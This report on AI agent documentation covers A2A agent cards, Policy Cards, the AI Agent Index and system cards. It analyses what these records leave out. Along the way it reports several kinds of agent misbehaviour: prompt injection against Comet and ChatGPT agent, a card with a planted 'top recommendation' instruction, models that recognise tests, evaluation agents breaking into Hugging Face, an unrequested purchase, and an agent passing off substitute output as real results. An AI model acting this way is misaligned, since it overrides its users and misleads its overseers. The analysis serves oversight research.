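Agents already publish one kind of record about themselves, a card defined by the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A lets one agent delegate work to another, while MCP connects an agent to tools. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software developers. An agent that uses the protocol can publish its A2A card at a fixed location on its web domain. Another agent, such as one that works for the supplier, can download the card and use it to decide whether to send a request.

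The card has 14 standard fields, of which eight are compulsory. For the office assistant, they might contain the following:

| Field | Required? | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and version | Yes | "Office assistant", "Arranges deliveries with suppliers", 1.0 |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Where and in what format to contact it |
| Capabilities | Yes | Whether it can stream replies or send notifications |
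| Default input and output modes | Yes | Plain text |
| Skills | Yes | "Agree a delivery date" |
| Provider | No | The employer |
| Security schemes and security requirements | No | How a caller must identify itself |
| Signatures | No | Cryptographic proof of the card's origin |
| Documentation and icon links | No | A help page and a logo |

Some of these names could mislead a reader. "Capabilities" refers to features of the communication protocol, not to dangerous capabilities. The security fields cover the supplier's access to the assistant and don't list what the assistant itself can access.

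The skills come closest to describing what the agent does. Each has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and it may include sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept", representing behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy. A skill thus advertises a service, and the agent may have abilities that its card doesn't list. The assistant's card could list only "Agree a delivery date" even if the assistant also had a payment card and could spend without approval.

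The card has no standard field for tools, limits or human oversight. This is deliberate, because A2A is designed for agents that keep their tools, memory and models hidden from one another. In the documentation for its own agents, the software company Storyteq tells readers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection, since it governs tool access separately. Leaving these details out lets two companies cooperate without revealing their internal systems, and an attacker learns less from the card.

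Operators can publish more by offering a longer card to callers who have logged in, or by declaring a protocol extension that includes the agent's limits. But other agents can use such an extension only if their developers have also adopted it.

### What a signature proves

A2A card signatures are optional. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains how they work. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The recipient converts the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the content since the publisher signed it, the check fails. The recipient must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

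A valid signature therefore shows who issued the card and that nobody has changed it, but not that its claims are true. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) emphasizes that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what an agent can do. An honest card can also become false. If the employer signs a card whose description includes "never buys without approval" and removes the approval step a week later, the signature remains valid because the card has not changed. Signed web requests have the same weakness, since they identify a sender without showing what it can do.

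Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for cards in use by probing 36.1 million web domains. They found only 310 valid cards, although they probably missed many inside company networks. Two annotators read every card and agreed on 96.8% of their initial labels. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies, and its description included an instruction to make that agent "the top recommendation".

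These labels describe only the text of the cards, because the annotators did not test how the agents behaved. Automated screening has the same limitation. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inserted manipulations into real cards, the best language model detected 97.0% of the manipulations and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered cards. This is good evidence that software can catch suspicious wording, but a plausible false statement about an agent's permissions might not contain any.

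### The cards that practitioners want

The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked for a different kind of agent card, which they compared to a nutrition label. It would name the agent's owner and developer and list the tools, MCP connections and other agents it interacts with. It would also cover the agent's direct abilities, expected behaviour and risk assessment. Two further items address problems that A2A cards leave open:

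- **An autonomy level**, such as task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, would help a company decide how much governance the agent needs. This scale is coarser than the five levels of Feng and colleagues.
- **Evidence of least privilege** would show that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task requires, and that it has not simply inherited its creator's access.

Elsayed and Jones do not specify what would count as such evidence. One could compare what each login allows with what the task needs. If the assistant only arranges deliveries, it might need just one folder of supplier messages, and a login that opens the entire mailbox would give it too much access. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly advises that a connector's credentials should reach only what its tools need, with read access kept separate from write access.

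Elsayed and Jones propose keeping the cards accurate by having governance software generate them directly from the platforms where agents run. They would also add a graph of each agent's connections, because an agent may reach sensitive data through another agent that does not appear among its own tools. One interviewee wanted to see "second degree" and "third degree" relationships.

The evidence of demand for these cards is limited. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the request came from ten interviews. They also report a survey of 370 executives, in which 80.2% rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The reported results do not cover agent cards. The cards would serve a company's own executives, builders and security staff, so the supplier would see one only if the company chose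 to share it.

### Rules in machine-readable form

A record can also start from the rules. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that accompanies a deployed agent and sets out what it must and must not do. Mavračić argues that model cards and system cards mainly describe how developers built and tested a system, whereas a Policy Card would apply to a particular deployment. Its central rules have five parts, which for the office assistant might look like this:

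| Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Send | Email from the employee's account | Recipient is an existing supplier | Allow |
| Office assistant | Attach | Price lists | Recipient is outside the company | Deny |
| Office assistant | Pay | Company payment card | Any purchase | Require escalation |

The card would answer several of the supplier's questions directly. Its ten main sections include the deployment's scope, actions the agent must always take, the events to log and the procedure for changing the policy. Any exception to a rule needs a named approver, a justification and a time limit. Each version has a number, so an auditor can see what changed.

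Mavračić provides a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent, for example that it does not expire before it takes effect. The program does not check the agent itself. Software can use a Policy Card to enforce its rules, and the agent can also read the card as guidance. The rules work as permissions if the harness applies them, but if the model only reads them, compliance depends on the model's propensities, as it did when Operator made its unrequested purchase. The supplier would need to know which arrangement the employer had chosen.

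Even enforced rules work only as well as they are worded. The supplier would need to know what happens when the assistant tries an action that no rule covers. The assistant could also easily get around a rule written for a particular action by accident. For example, it could obey the ban on attaching price lists and still copy every price into the body of an email.

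## The AI Agent Index

The supplier could also look up the product behind the office assistant in the AI Agent Index, which has had two editions. For the first, Casper and colleagues described 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, using 33 fields. For the second, Staufer and colleagues described 30 agents as of December 31, 2025, using 45 fields for each. They released this 2025 edition in February 2026, and a revised version of the paper appeared at a conference in June. The 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website in August 2026.

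### Fewer agents in more depth

Casper and colleagues found agents hard to catalogue because developers documented them very unevenly and it was sometimes unclear whether a system qualified. They advised later researchers to limit either breadth or depth, for instance by setting a higher bar for agency or social impact. Staufer and colleagues chose depth over breadth because they expected the most widely deployed agents to have the largest effects and wanted people to annotate each agent carefully. They accept that language models with search could cover more agents.

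An agent had to pass three sets of tests to enter the 2025 edition:

- **Agency, with all four tests required.** The agent reaches at least L2, can reliably make three tool calls on its own towards a high-level goal, has write access to a computer and a choice of tools, and can handle vague instructions across related tasks.
- **Impact, with any one test sufficient.** The agent drew at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several recognised groups, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
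- **Practicality, with all three tests required.** The agent is open to the public, works with little setup and no software engineering, and can do general-purpose tasks.

The researchers found 95 candidates by querying ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their research modes. They checked the list against other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese products. The coding agents Cursor and Devin and the legal agent Harvey were candidates but were left out, presumably because they are too specialised. Claude Code was included because it can do general tasks by writing code. The final list has 12 chat products, 13 enterprise platforms for building workplace agents, and five browser agents.

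The new rules make it hard to compare the editions. In the first, 13 of 67 systems (19%) had a public safety policy, while in the second, the developers of 15 of 30 agents (50%) referred to a safety framework. Developers may have become more open, but the first edition included 18 academic projects, and the second mostly covers agents from large companies, which are more likely to have such documents. The researchers also rewrote all but nine of the fields.

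### What an entry contains

Seven of the researchers filled in the entries. Each took a group of fields across all 30 agents, so that the same person judged, say, every agent's approval rules. These fields bear most directly on access and oversight:

| Field | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| Observation space | Sources of information, including the internet and MCP connectors |
| Action space | Tools that can change something, and whether the agent can affect the real world without approval |
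| Autonomy level | A level or range from L1 to L5 |
| User approval requirements | Which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, and whether the user can revoke it |
| Execution monitoring | How users can see what the agent does, live or afterwards |
| Emergency stop | Controls for stopping the agent, especially one that runs continuously or starts automatically |
| Sandboxing and containment | Whether the agent runs in a virtual machine, on the user's computer or elsewhere |

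The index has no field for the accounts or credentials an agent uses, which vary by customer. For platforms where customers build their own agents, annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. An entry may therefore describe much more access than a particular company's agent has.

The entries are also short. Filled cells average 14 words, and the action space in the *Claude Code* entry is just "File system, bash commands, MCP". This is correct, but like any list that includes an open-ended tool such as a bash terminal, it doesn't show everything the agent can do.

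Annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information for a field, "None" when they confirmed an absence, and "Not applicable" when the field was irrelevant to the agent. An agent with "None found" in its stop field may still have a stop button that its developer never documented. The first edition used "None" or "Unknown" for missing information, so readers could easily have concluded that an agent lacked a feature that was only undocumented.

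The 2025 edition's totals partly undo this improvement. Staufer and colleagues use one colour for "None" and "None found" in the chart behind their headline figure of 227 empty cells, so the figure may include confirmed absences. Annotators marked a few published cells "unsure", meaning that the information might exist somewhere. The chart has no category for these cells and presumably counts them as filled.

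### Where the empty cells are

The eight safety fields account for 240 cells, of which 135 (56%) are empty. Of the other 1,110 cells, 92 (about 8%) are empty. Developers clearly publish less about safety than about the rest of their products, but the comparison is a little unfair because many of the other fields record things a company can hardly hide, such as its name and website, and four only record whether the agent met the impact tests.

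Another flaw in the safety total is that it counts a lack of reported incidents as missing information. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and an agent with none reported gets "None found", which is treated as an empty cell. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported concerns for eight agents, so the other 22 apparently add 22 empty cells to the total. Without this field, 113 of 210 safety cells would be empty. That is still 54%, so the main finding holds, but the flaw matters more for individual agents. Claude Code is the only agent with all eight safety cells filled, and its incident cell is filled only because it was used in a cyber espionage campaign.

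Enterprise agents have the largest share of empty safety cells, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. Some published accounts put browser agents first, including the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), which gives 64% for browser agents and 63% for enterprise agents. These figures match a caption in one version of the paper that swapped the two labels. The caption assigned browser agents 67 of 104 cells, but the five browser agents, with eight fields each, have only 40. The university also reported 198 empty cells overall, the figure before the revision.

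### Autonomy levels of real products

Staufer and colleagues put chat agents at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. They give enterprise platforms two ranges. The platform's AI works at L1 to L2 while helping a customer design an agent. The deployed agent often runs at L3 to L5, because an event such as a new email can start it without human involvement.

The levels of individual products don't fit these ranges very well:

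| Product | Category | Level | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Chat | L1–L2 | Returns to the user after each turn |
| Codex | Chat | L1–L3 | Can carry out a plan in several steps |
| Claude Code | Chat | L1–L4 | Like a chatbot when planning; can take many steps when approvals are automatic |
| Perplexity | Chat | L2, or L5 for Deep Research | None beside the chart |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Browser | L2–L4 | None beside the chart |
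| Comet | Browser | L4–L5 | No requests for approval seen |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Enterprise | L1 in design, L3 deployed | None beside the chart |

Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent reach L4 even though they are chat products, and Atlas, a browser, can go as low as L2. The claim that browser agents offer little chance to intervene is based mainly on two products, Comet and Browser Use, but the paper's charts list Browser Use as an enterprise agent.

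The ratings also depend on judgement. According to the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry, once a user has marked a folder as trusted, Codex works there without interruption and asks only before it leaves the folder or its sandbox. That seems to make the user an approver, which would put Codex at L4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme. The entry rates it L1 to L3, partly on the basis of three sentences that also appear word for word in the Index's *Gemini* entry. Those sentences describe an agent that always comes back to the user for instructions, which fits Gemini but is a poor description of Codex in a trusted folder.

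A range as wide as L1 to L4 mostly shows that the user can change the settings. Such a range would not help the supplier much, because the employer might have chosen either end.

### Approval, monitoring and stopping

Staufer and colleagues found two common approval patterns. Three agents that run in a terminal request approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents request it only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions live.

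Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise agents, it is unclear from the public documents whether a customer can inspect a single run. This could matter a lot to the supplier. If the office assistant sent a confidential price list to the wrong company, the employer would need a trace to find out what else it had sent.

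Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others can run on their own but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM's watsonx, n8n and HubSpot's agent builder. The paper does not account for the other six. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw a deployment. An employer might hesitate to stop an agent over one doubtful email if doing so would also halt the agents that handle invoices.

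None of this helps outsiders who do not know they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, while six use browser labels and home or local internet addresses that make their visits resemble a person's. The platforms usually leave disclosure to the customer, so the supplier would depend on the employer to mention that the assistant is software.

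### Sandboxing

A sandbox confines a program to chosen files, networks or other resources without relying on the user's attention or the model's training. For example, Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. It also has an optional sandbox that isolates its terminal commands from other files and from the network. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can work with fewer approval prompts because a mistaken command can do less damage.

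Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for nine of the 30 agents, mainly terminal tools and browser agents. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, usually on the developer's servers. It keeps an agent away from the files on the user's machine, but it does not limit what the agent can do on a website where the user has logged in. The nine agents therefore have quite different protections. A sandbox around a terminal would not stop the office assistant from placing an order through its browser.

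The other 21 agents may not all lack sandboxes. In the Gemini entry, the sandboxing cell contains "None found", but the action-space cell lists "sandboxed code execution" among Gemini's built-in tools. Perhaps the annotator thought sandboxing one tool didn't count as sandboxing the agent, but the entry gives no reason.

### Perplexity Comet

Perplexity advertises Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, for managing inboxes, ordering groceries and tracking finances. Staufer and colleagues use it as their main example of high autonomy with little disclosure. They rate it L4 to L5 and call this the highest rating in the Index, although their chart puts Perplexity's Deep Research at L5.

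The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry shows how the annotator reached this rating. Comet did not pause for feedback, and the user had little opportunity to take over. The annotator could not decide between L4 and L5 because they had not "run into scenarios where it asks for user approval". That observation is reasonable, but it does not show that Comet never asks. For instance, an annotator who had not tried to buy anything would not have seen a payment prompt. The approval field contains "Not applicable", but approval is relevant to a browser that can order groceries, so "None found" would have been more accurate.

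The paper states that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated" and gives users no means of involvement while it works. According to the entry, however, users can pause or stop it at any time and watch a full trace of its actions. A stop button is compatible with L5, where the user keeps an emergency switch, but someone who read only the paper could easily conclude that Comet doesn't have one.

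The evidence that Perplexity discloses little is stronger. Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework, sandboxing, outside testing or benchmark scores for Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection (attacks that use planted instructions), but they found no account of how the company tested Comet's safety or what the results were.

Even so, only four of Comet's eight safety cells are empty, slightly fewer than average. One of the filled cells lists incidents that outsiders reported. Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that Comet could follow commands hidden in the text of a web page. Other researchers used a malicious link to extract data from services connected to Comet. Counting filled cells gives these findings the same weight as a safety test published by Perplexity.

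The action-space cell in Comet's entry lists only "Actions in the browser", but the incidents cell also cites outside reports of a hidden MCP interface that could run commands on the user's computer. If those reports were right, Comet could do much more than the action-space cell suggests. An annotator working from the developer's public description would have had little chance of noticing this.

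Comet is also hard for websites to recognise. Its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and third parties report that it identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". A shop owner whose website Comet visited could not look up its entry in the index, because nothing in the visit would reveal that it was Comet.

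### What a filled cell is evidence of

Claude Code has the most complete safety record in the Index. Four of its eight safety cells cover the product's guardrails, sandboxing, vulnerability reporting and incidents. The other four, on evaluated risks, internal tests, outside tests and benchmark results, all cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic (2025) describes as an account of its evaluations of that model.

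Under the annotation guide, annotators record the safety features of agents, not of the underlying models. An evaluation of a model alone does not count "unless properly contextualized", an exception the guide does not define. Claude Code's cells might fall under it because they cite a section on agentic misuse and a benchmark of attacks on models that use tools, which are closer to an agent's work than a question-and-answer test. But the cells do not list the harness, tools or permissions used in those tests, so a reader of the Index cannot tell how closely the tests resembled Claude Code.

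These details would change what the results mean. A test of how often Opus 4.5 follows a planted instruction is useful evidence about one component of Claude Code, but it does not show whether the approval prompts would catch the resulting command or whether the sandbox would contain it. Claude Code's users can also choose other Claude models, to which the results for Opus 4.5 may not apply. Even if every statement in the cells is correct, they are weak evidence about the agent.

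The same ambiguity affects one of the Index's best-known findings, that only four agents have their own system cards. The paper gives this number twice and names ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In its case study of ChatGPT Agent, however, it counts two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The entries for these products support neither list:

| Product | What the Index's entry cites | Agent-specific card? |
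|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | A system card for the agent | Yes |
| Codex | An addendum about Codex | Yes |
| Claude Code | The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 | Only if a model's card can count |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | No entry of its own; cited for guardrails in the Gemini entry | No, a model card |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) reports benchmark scores for a model that developers access through an API and that is not one of the 30 indexed agents. The Gemini entry takes its safety evaluations from the card for another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a strict reading, only ChatGPT Agent and Codex have their own cards among these four products, and they are not the pair in the case study.

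An agent's system card and its Index entry can describe different versions of the agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers a cloud version of Codex, in which each agent runs in its own container without internet access. The Index entry covers the version that runs in a terminal on the user's machine and can search the web. A reader who combined the two records might wrongly conclude that the local version had no internet access.

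The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page makes a stronger claim, that 13 agents show "frontier levels of autonomy" and only four of them disclose safety evaluations of the agent. It names the same four products. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use cannot be one of the 13 because it is not in the Index, and the Gemini app, rated L1 to L2, hardly shows frontier autonomy. The number of these agents with disclosed safety evaluations is therefore probably three at most.

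The figures for outside testing have a similar problem. The paper names Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as agents with documented third-party tests, but it counts 23 agents with no information on such tests, which leaves seven with some. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists biological safety tests by the organisation SecureBio, but ChatGPT Agent is not among the three named. Claude Code's cell cites the benchmark of tool attacks from the company Gray Swan, and Gemini's mentions external raters whom Google does not name. The researchers may have decided that some of these filled cells did not describe real third-party tests. If so, readers need to make the same judgement about every other filled cell.

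These errors do not weaken the Index's main conclusion, because if two agents have their own system cards instead of four, developers disclose even less than Staufer and colleagues reported. But they do show that a filled cell only establishes that someone has published something relevant. To learn about the agent, a reader has to follow the link and check which system the source describes.

### How the researchers checked the entries

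Staufer and colleagues relied on public material such as product documentation, company blogs and demonstration videos. They sometimes created accounts and tried the products, as the Comet entry shows, but they ran no systematic tests. They counted 20 agents as having documented stop controls because someone had described or seen the controls, but they did not check, for example, whether a stop button halts an agent partway through a purchase.

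Seven developers had published the code of their agent's harness, including OpenAI for Codex and Google for Gemini CLI. For these agents, the annotators read the documentation and introductory files but did not analyse the code. This seems like a missed opportunity, because the harness applies the agent's permissions, and the annotators could have checked the developer's description against the code without any experiment. However, reading the code would have taken a long time, and the other 23 agents are closed.

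A second annotator reviewed every cell, and the researchers resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350, or under 3%. This rate measures how often a reviewer objected to an existing answer. Two people who filled in the same cells separately might have disagreed more often, especially about autonomy levels. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. Like the second annotator, the model had the existing answer from the start, so its output may have been biased toward that answer.

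Developers had the best chance of catching mistakes in the index. On December 12, 2025, Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11. Only 23% responded, down from 36% for the first edition. The researchers attribute the drop to the absence of academic projects, whose creators had replied more often. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

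A company that did not reply may have found no errors, or nobody there may have read the email, so its silence does not confirm its entry. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, and the published entries do not show which cells a developer has corrected or approved. The supplier would therefore have to treat a statement that OpenAI or Perplexity had checked the same as one that nobody at the company had seen.

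### Agents that the Index leaves out

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours large companies and well-known consumer products, so the Index cannot show whether smaller developers are more open or more secretive. The annotators read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have understated what developers publish in other languages. Companies may also have safety tests and internal controls that they have not published.

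Publishing an index can change what companies disclose. Casper and colleagues worried that developers might game theirs by releasing superficial information to fill cells, which is partly why they did not turn the results into scorecards. This could easily happen without anyone intending it, since a single link to a model's system card fills four cells in the Claude Code entry.

The Index also excludes agents that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues consider the internal agents at frontier AI companies much more opaque than the products they studied. The employer's office assistant would have no entry either, because it is not a public product. The supplier could look up only the platform behind the assistant, and only if the employer named that platform.

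## How developers' system cards describe an agent's environment

For the best-documented agents, the safety cells in the Index link to a system card. A supplier who opened one would find dozens of test results and would need to know what the agent could access during each test, because the same model may have different tools in the developer's tests, in the product customers use, and when the developer's own staff use it.

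### Three environments

In a test environment, the developer or an outside tester gives the model a task, some tools and often made-up data. In the public product, the model works on live websites and real accounts, with whatever approval prompts and monitors the developer has added. Inside the company, the model also does real work, but staff may give it access to things no customer has, such as the developer's own code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same division, covering sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

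Suppose the developer of the office assistant tests its model on an invented mailbox and the model leaks no confidential files. The supplier would learn very little from this result if the test mailbox couldn't send mail.

Agents can also reach more in a test than the developer intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company then imposed strict controls on training and evaluations to address the vulnerabilities the incident had exposed. Before the break-in, a developer could have sincerely but wrongly described such a test as isolated.

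### When a result carries over

A result can sometimes carry over from one environment to another even when the tools differ. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of contextual capabilities suggests when. An extra tool can only add to what a system could do, because the system can leave the tool unused. If T is the set of affordances in the test and P is the set in the product, then:

- If the model succeeded at a task with T, and P includes everything in T, the model could also succeed in the product.
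- If the model cannot do the task with T, and T includes everything in P, it cannot do the task in the product either.

If two environments each have something the other lacks, a result from one doesn't show what the agent can do in the other. A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a success. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an agent released in July 2025, treats the agent's dangerous-capability scores as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding might have raised them.

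Safeguards should be considered separately because they restrict a model instead of adding to what it can do. A model that behaves well without a monitor or approval prompt should usually behave at least as well with them. If it behaves badly in a test without these safeguards, the test does not show how often they would have stopped it.

Even a test with exactly the same tools and safeguards as deployment may overstate how well a model behaves, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for those two models, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always recognise when they are being tested. That goes well beyond the finding, but even a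 smaller effect would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

### How much the harness and tools matter

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform, using a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. For each of two private biology benchmarks, SecureBio chose five questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually failed and five that it always answered correctly. During the tests, the agent's behaviour apparently changed unexpectedly. It had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began to answer after a single reasoning step that usually took about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's.

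OpenAI links the drop to an apparent change in the product's "agent" functionality. It does not report the scores, and ten questions per benchmark is a small sample. The testers could not tell whether the harness, the model or some setting had changed. Because the product's name stayed the same, a record that identified it only as "ChatGPT agent" would have covered both behaviours.

SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent on ten questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On 25 virology questions, it did no better than o3. These results suggest that the agent's search abilities helped more than any improvement in its knowledge of biology, although SecureBio's choice of the ten questions put o3 at a disadvantage.

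Two system cards give different error rates for OpenAI's o3, and both can be correct because the model had web browsing in only one of the tests. With browsing, o3 answered 95.4% of questions correctly and 4.6% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions. o3's own system card reports worse results from an earlier test without browsing.

Help from people can affect an agent's results as much as a tool can. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the model had to break into a simulated online shop and extract sensitive data from its cloud storage. No model managed this alone or with a rough plan, but o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all succeeded with high accuracy when testers supplied part of the solution code. Reporting only the failures might suggest that the task was far beyond these models.

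Harness changes can also affect speed. OpenAI updated the harness of its coding agent Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model and harness together completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination. OpenAI credits both the model and the harness, but the figure does not separate their contributions. Customers who run Astra in another harness, such as that of the coding agent Devin, might see a quite different gain.

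### ChatGPT agent at launch

The ChatGPT agent card is now a historical document, but it covers one product in enough detail to show how a card can describe an environment. The agent combined a remote visual browser, a terminal for running code, multi-step web research and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI described several limits on these tools:

| Limit | How it worked | What applied it | Described as "at launch"? |
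|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal network access | Only GET requests, for images, certain datasets and related information | The product | Yes |
| Memory | Switched off | The product | Yes |
| Watch mode | Paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation | The product | Yes |
| Custom developer messages | Not available | The product | Yes |
| Blocked websites | Kept the agent off certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activity | The product | No |
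| Confirmations | The agent asked before actions such as purchases and emails | The model's training | No |

A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page or file. Limiting the terminal to a few kinds of download made it much harder for a hijacked agent to send private data out through the terminal. The limit did not cover the visual browser, which could still fill in forms. OpenAI lists the risk that the agent might type personal information into an online form when the user had not expected to share it.

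Switching off memory was similarly limited, since it stopped attackers from using planted instructions to extract stored memories, but the agent could still read whatever the user had connected or logged into. Watch mode addressed part of that risk by turning on when the agent used the visual browser on certain sites, such as email or banking, and staying on for the rest of the task. As OpenAI described it, watch mode would not have covered an agent that read the same files through a connector.

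OpenAI reserved the right to revisit the terminal limits, the memory setting and watch mode. These limits applied "at launch", with no stated end date, so a reader can rely on them only for July 2025 and shortly after.

### Confirmations and the limits of the tests

The card's material on confirmations is the most relevant to the supplier's concerns, because a confirmation lets the user see an email or purchase before it goes through. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, then measured its "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions for which it asked first. Overall recall was 91.0%, about the same as for two versions of Operator, the company's earlier browser agent (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test itself.

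The agent did better on critical actions. It asked in 100.0% of test cases that involved editing permissions, such as those on a cloud document, 100.0% of those that involved financial transactions, and 99.9% of those that involved high-stakes communications. OpenAI does not give the number of cases beside these scores, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, if an agent asked in all 300 cases of a test, its true failure rate could still be around 1%.

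These percentages also depend on the model's judgement of what is critical, because the model, not the harness, decides when to ask. For example, a model may classify an email that moves a delivery date as routine when it is very important to the supplier.

The card includes a separate test of whether the agent refused financial tasks that OpenAI wanted it to turn down altogether, including transfers between accounts. The agent refused 89% of these high-stakes tasks, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. An agent that wrongly accepted a transfer might still have asked for confirmation, and watch mode might have kept the user at the screen. Neither the refusal rate nor the confirmation rate therefore measures how often unwanted transfers would have gone through.

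The same problem affects the tests of prompt injection. OpenAI warns that these results measure "only the model's behavior" and not its full set of safeguards:

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator (o3) resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
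| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

In the last row, about a third of the attacks succeeded against the model alone. The product also had monitors, filters, confirmations and watch mode, which would presumably have stopped some of them, but the table contains no result for the whole product. The gap between the two browsers is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI generated the examples for the text browser synthetically and based those for the visual browser on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The visual browser may have been more vulnerable, or the attacks on it may have been better.

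The test environment for dangerous capabilities differed even more from the product. OpenAI gave the model over 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a vulnerable program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a Linux system with standard hacking tools and a harness for running commands, but no web browsing. The public product had browsing and a terminal with very restricted network access.

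Success in these tests would not show that a customer could use ChatGPT agent to attack a server, because the product's terminal could not send most kinds of request. Failure would not rule it out either, because a customer's agent, unlike the tested one, could look for help online.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove browsing. The challenges were public, so a model with a browser might have found the solutions and scored well without solving the challenges itself. A test of a model's skill may therefore have to differ from the product. In that case, the developer could run another test with the product's own tools to show what a customer's agent can do.

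An agent can also fail for reasons outside the model. SecureBio asked the agent to use a program for generating protein sequences, but the agent could not install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. OpenAI does not explain why the installation failed, but the terminal's network limits are a plausible cause. An agent with ordinary internet access might have completed the task.

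### The same agent in the Index

The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index contains two statements about memory that seem to conflict. According to the memory field, the agent can access the user's chat history and "a store of memories", but the guardrails field, citing the system card, lists memory as disabled at launch.

Both could be true if OpenAI switched memory on between July and the end of 2025. The annotator may also have taken the first statement from documents about ChatGPT in general. This seems possible because the entry elsewhere refers readers to ChatGPT for whether the agent identifies itself to people, and describes its compliance with standards as "likely same as ChatGPT". The Index had different annotators fill in different groups of fields, which makes such a conflict easier to miss.

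The difference would matter to the supplier because, if the agent can use memories, details from one customer's negotiation might come up in another's, and an attacker has more to steal. A dated entry such as "off on July 17, on by December 31" would have resolved the conflict.

The entry also lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o as the available models, but the card describes a model in the o3 family. If the agent had switched to one of the newer models by the end of 2025, the card's confirmation and injection scores no longer applied to it. The annotator may again have copied a list that applied to ChatGPT as a whole.

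The two records agree on other points. At the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index still described the terminal's network access as limited, and it listed watch mode and approval for purchases. It added that business customers could connect custom tools through MCP, so their agents could do things that OpenAI's launch tests had not covered.

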